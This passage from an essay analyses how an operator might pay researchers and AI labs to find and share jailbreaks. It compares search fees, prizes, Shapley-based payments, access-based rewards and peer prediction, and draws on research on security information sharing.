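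The size of the prize is a problem too. Suppose a search costs $5,000 and has a 2 per cent chance of success. A researcher would need a prize of $250,000 to break even on average, five times what OpenAI offers. The operator could instead commission 50 searches. It would spend the same $250,000 for each expected finding, but researchers would no longer face a 98 per cent chance of losing $5,000 on each search.

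Since 2015, Google has paid researchers to look for vulnerabilities, even if they find none. Its products had become harder to break, and Google (2015) worried that researchers would get discouraged. Google's *Vulnerability Research Grant Rules* offer proven researchers between $500 and $3,133.70 up front, plus the normal bounty if they find something. Finding nothing doesn't hurt their chances of another grant. Google says it offers grants instead of just raising its bounties because it also benefits from knowing where flaws are hard to find. One type of grant pays people to test whether a recent fix works, a kind of checking that bounties do little to encourage.

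AI labs also commission red-teaming, but they usually don't publish what they pay. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security company Cathedral would test its systems alongside its own staff. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes a mixed workforce of employees, outside contractors, crowdworkers and volunteers. Some outside experts receive credits for using the models, or a boost to their reputation, instead of money. Employees may be unable to speak publicly about what they find. If the pool's operator hired the testers, they would depend less on the lab whose model they were testing.

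A fixed fee carries the risk that someone takes the money and barely searches. Google limits this risk by choosing researchers with a good record, though its survey about what they tried is optional. A pool could require search logs and pay the fee in stages, but checking them would take staff time, and a language model can write a convincing log.

### A mixed scheme

An operator could combine a fee, a prize and a small royalty, so that each makes up for a weakness in the others.

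| Payment | When the operator pays it | What it is meant to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Search fee | During an agreed search, against logs | Researchers can't afford searches that will probably fail |
| Severity prize | After confirming a new failure | A fee alone gives no reason to search well or report quickly |
| Payment for measured benefit | After labs have tested the records | A prize gives no reason to supply clean, complete records |

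In the example above, a $4,000 fee and a $50,000 prize would let a researcher break even, since a 2 per cent chance of the prize is worth $1,000. But someone who took the fee and skipped the search would come out $4,000 ahead, so the prize alone wouldn't make anyone do the work, and the logs would still matter.

Suppose the operator in the three-contributor example sets aside $30 for search fees, $50 for the prize and $20 for measured benefit, which it divides by Shapley value. All three contributors did comparable searches, but only C found something new. A and B each get $10 for searching and $6 for benefit, a total of $16. C gets $10 for searching, the $50 prize and $8 for benefit, a total of $68.

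C's pay now depends much less on which test the operator uses. With the test in which 99.9 per cent of prompts came from the common family, C's total would fall from $68 to about $60, whereas under Shapley payments alone it fell from $40 to 10 cents. Copying also earns less. If A opened a second account with the same records, its total would rise by $2 instead of $10, as long as the operator didn't pay a second search fee.

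The division into $30, $50 and $20 is arbitrary, though, and C now gets more than the $40 its data is worth to the labs. That may be fair if C took a large risk, but it is wasteful if C found the failure by accident. Google's grants include the first two kinds of payment, but there seem to be no published tests of all three together, for jailbreaks or anything else.

In its latest changes, OpenAI raised its security bounties and promised to pay the difference on rewards from the previous 30 days. This is a small example of how topping up earlier rewards can reduce what researchers lose by reporting early.

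### Access instead of money

Labs could also reward one another with access. In the simplest version, each member sees the others' records only if it supplies its own. The Forum's unpaid exchange may already rely on an informal expectation of this kind. More elaborate schemes give each member a model, or a set of data, whose quality depends on what that member contributed.

Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2020) designed one in *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*. They value data by how much it reduces uncertainty about a model's parameters, so they need no test set. They calculate each party's Shapley value φ, then give it a model worth

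$$r_i=\left(\frac{\phi_i}{\phi_{\max}}\right)^{\rho} v(N)$$

Here φ_max is the largest Shapley value, v(N) is the worth of the full model, and ρ is a setting from 0 to 1. The top contributor always gets the full model. The operator makes the other contributors' models worse by adding random noise to the pooled data before training.

In the three-contributor example, C would get a model worth 100 with ρ = 1, and A and B would get models worth 75 each. With ρ = 0.5, A and B would get models worth about 87 each, and with ρ = 0 everyone would get a model worth 100. Lowering ρ therefore protects more people but weakens the reward for contributing.

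*Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, 2022) proposes a way to prevent free-riding. In the paper's theoretical setup, if everyone gets the shared model whatever they contribute, only the party with the cheapest data collects any, and it collects no more than it would have alone. The proposed mechanism instead gives each party a better model as it contributes more, so that the model's value to the party rises slightly faster than its costs. Suppose finding a record costs a lab $100. For each record beyond the number it would have collected anyway, the operator gives the lab a model worth $101 more. If full access is worth an extra $20,200 to the lab, it will contribute 200 more records.

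If the labs respond as the theory predicts, they all earn the full model and the operator never has to withhold anything. But the lab in this example spends $20,000 on producing data to gain $20,200, which leaves it only $200 better off. The basic version also requires the operator to know each lab's costs, and it counts records, so a lab could inflate its count by paraphrasing.

The main objection to both schemes is that withholding protective data harms people who had no say in what their lab contributed. With ρ = 1 in the example, A's model is worth 75, of which 60 comes from the common family, which A could already cover. A's users therefore get only 15 of the 40 points of protection against the rare failure. If that failure causes $40,000 of expected harm a year, as in the earlier calculation, they remain exposed to $25,000 of it, even though giving A the complete records would cost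 almost nothing.

The harm may not stay with A's users, either. Someone who wants help with a weapon can choose the least protected model that is capable of helping, so leaving one lab exposed can cancel out much of what the others gain from the fix. The schemes' defenders could reply that nobody would have found the failure without some pressure to contribute. That is a weak argument for withholding a fix for a biological weapons jailbreak, though a reasonable one for withholding a better spam filter. An operator could give every lab the urgent records and reward contributors with lower fees, computing credits or a larger say in running the pool.

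### Would rivals share anyway?

Economists studied this question for computer security long before AI labs began to exchange jailbreaks. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) found that firms spend less on their own security when they share information. Suppose two labs each need 100 hours of red-teaming, and half of what one lab learns is useful to the other. If they share, each needs only about 67 hours to reach the same level of protection. But each is tempted to take the other's findings and withhold its own, so Gordon and colleagues conclude that without some incentive, firms will share too little and spend too little on security.

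Competition doesn't necessarily make this worse. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model (*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, 2005), sharing and security spending reinforce each other, and sharing is worth more when the firms' products are close substitutes. That would be encouraging for chatbots, but the result depends on the model's assumptions about how customers respond.

Real data from the fight against phishing is less encouraging. Banks hire companies to shut down websites that impersonate them. *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) compared six months of lists from several sources, including two of these companies. Each company was unaware of many sites that others knew about, and those sites stayed online longer as a result. The companies treated their lists as a competitive advantage. But antivirus companies routinely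 shared samples of malicious software with their rivals, so an industry can get into the habit of sharing even without payment.

Paying could damage such a habit. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini describe an experiment with Israeli school pupils who collected money for charity. Unpaid pairs collected an average of about 239 shekels. Pairs promised 1 per cent of what they raised, paid from other funds, collected about 154, and those promised 10 per cent collected about 219. A royalty that gives C 10 cents could therefore be worse than no payment.

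A price could affect labs as well as school pupils, even though lawyers and managers decide what a lab shares. A lab that now sends a jailbreak to its rivals as a courtesy might start to treat it as property and wait for a contract before sending the next one. An operator could reduce this risk by paying outside researchers and leaving the labs' free exchange alone.

### Rewarding honest reports without a test

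Peer prediction is a way to pay for honest information when nobody can check the answers. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) introduced the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. The operator uses one person's report to forecast what another will report, then pays the first person based on how accurate the forecast was. If honest observations tend to agree, telling the truth is the best strategy as long as the others do too.

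Two labs can also agree without looking, for example by calling every jailbreak "severe". In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) propose paying for agreement on the same item minus agreement on different items. Suppose two labs test whether prompts work on a certain model, half of the prompts do, and each lab is right 90 per cent of the time. They agree on 82 per cent of shared prompts and would match on 50 per cent of unrelated ones, so each scores 0.32. If both always answer "works", they match 100 per cent of the time on both shared and unrelated prompts, so each scores zero.

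The reward for careful work shrinks when failures are rare. If only 1 per cent of the prompts work, the same two labs still agree on 82 per cent of shared prompts, but they would now also match on about 81 per cent of unrelated ones. Their score falls to 0.013, about a twenty-fifth of what it was, for the same amount of testing.

*Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction* (Chen, Shen and Zheng, 2020) applies the idea to buying whole datasets. The buyer pays each provider according to how much its data reveals about the other providers' data. In the three-contributor example, A and B would earn money because their records overlap, while C would get nothing because nobody else has seen its failure. Leave-one-out would pay only C. Peer prediction is therefore badly suited to paying for a discovery that only one party has made.

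Even when several parties hold the same information, they may all base their answers on an easier signal, such as whether a prompt mentions explosives. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argue in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that an operator that can check some answers itself often does better by relying on those checks alone. For C's failure, the operator could run the ten prompts. Peer prediction would be more useful for figures the operator can't check, such as how often each lab's users attempt a certain attack, because different labs' figures should rise and fall together.
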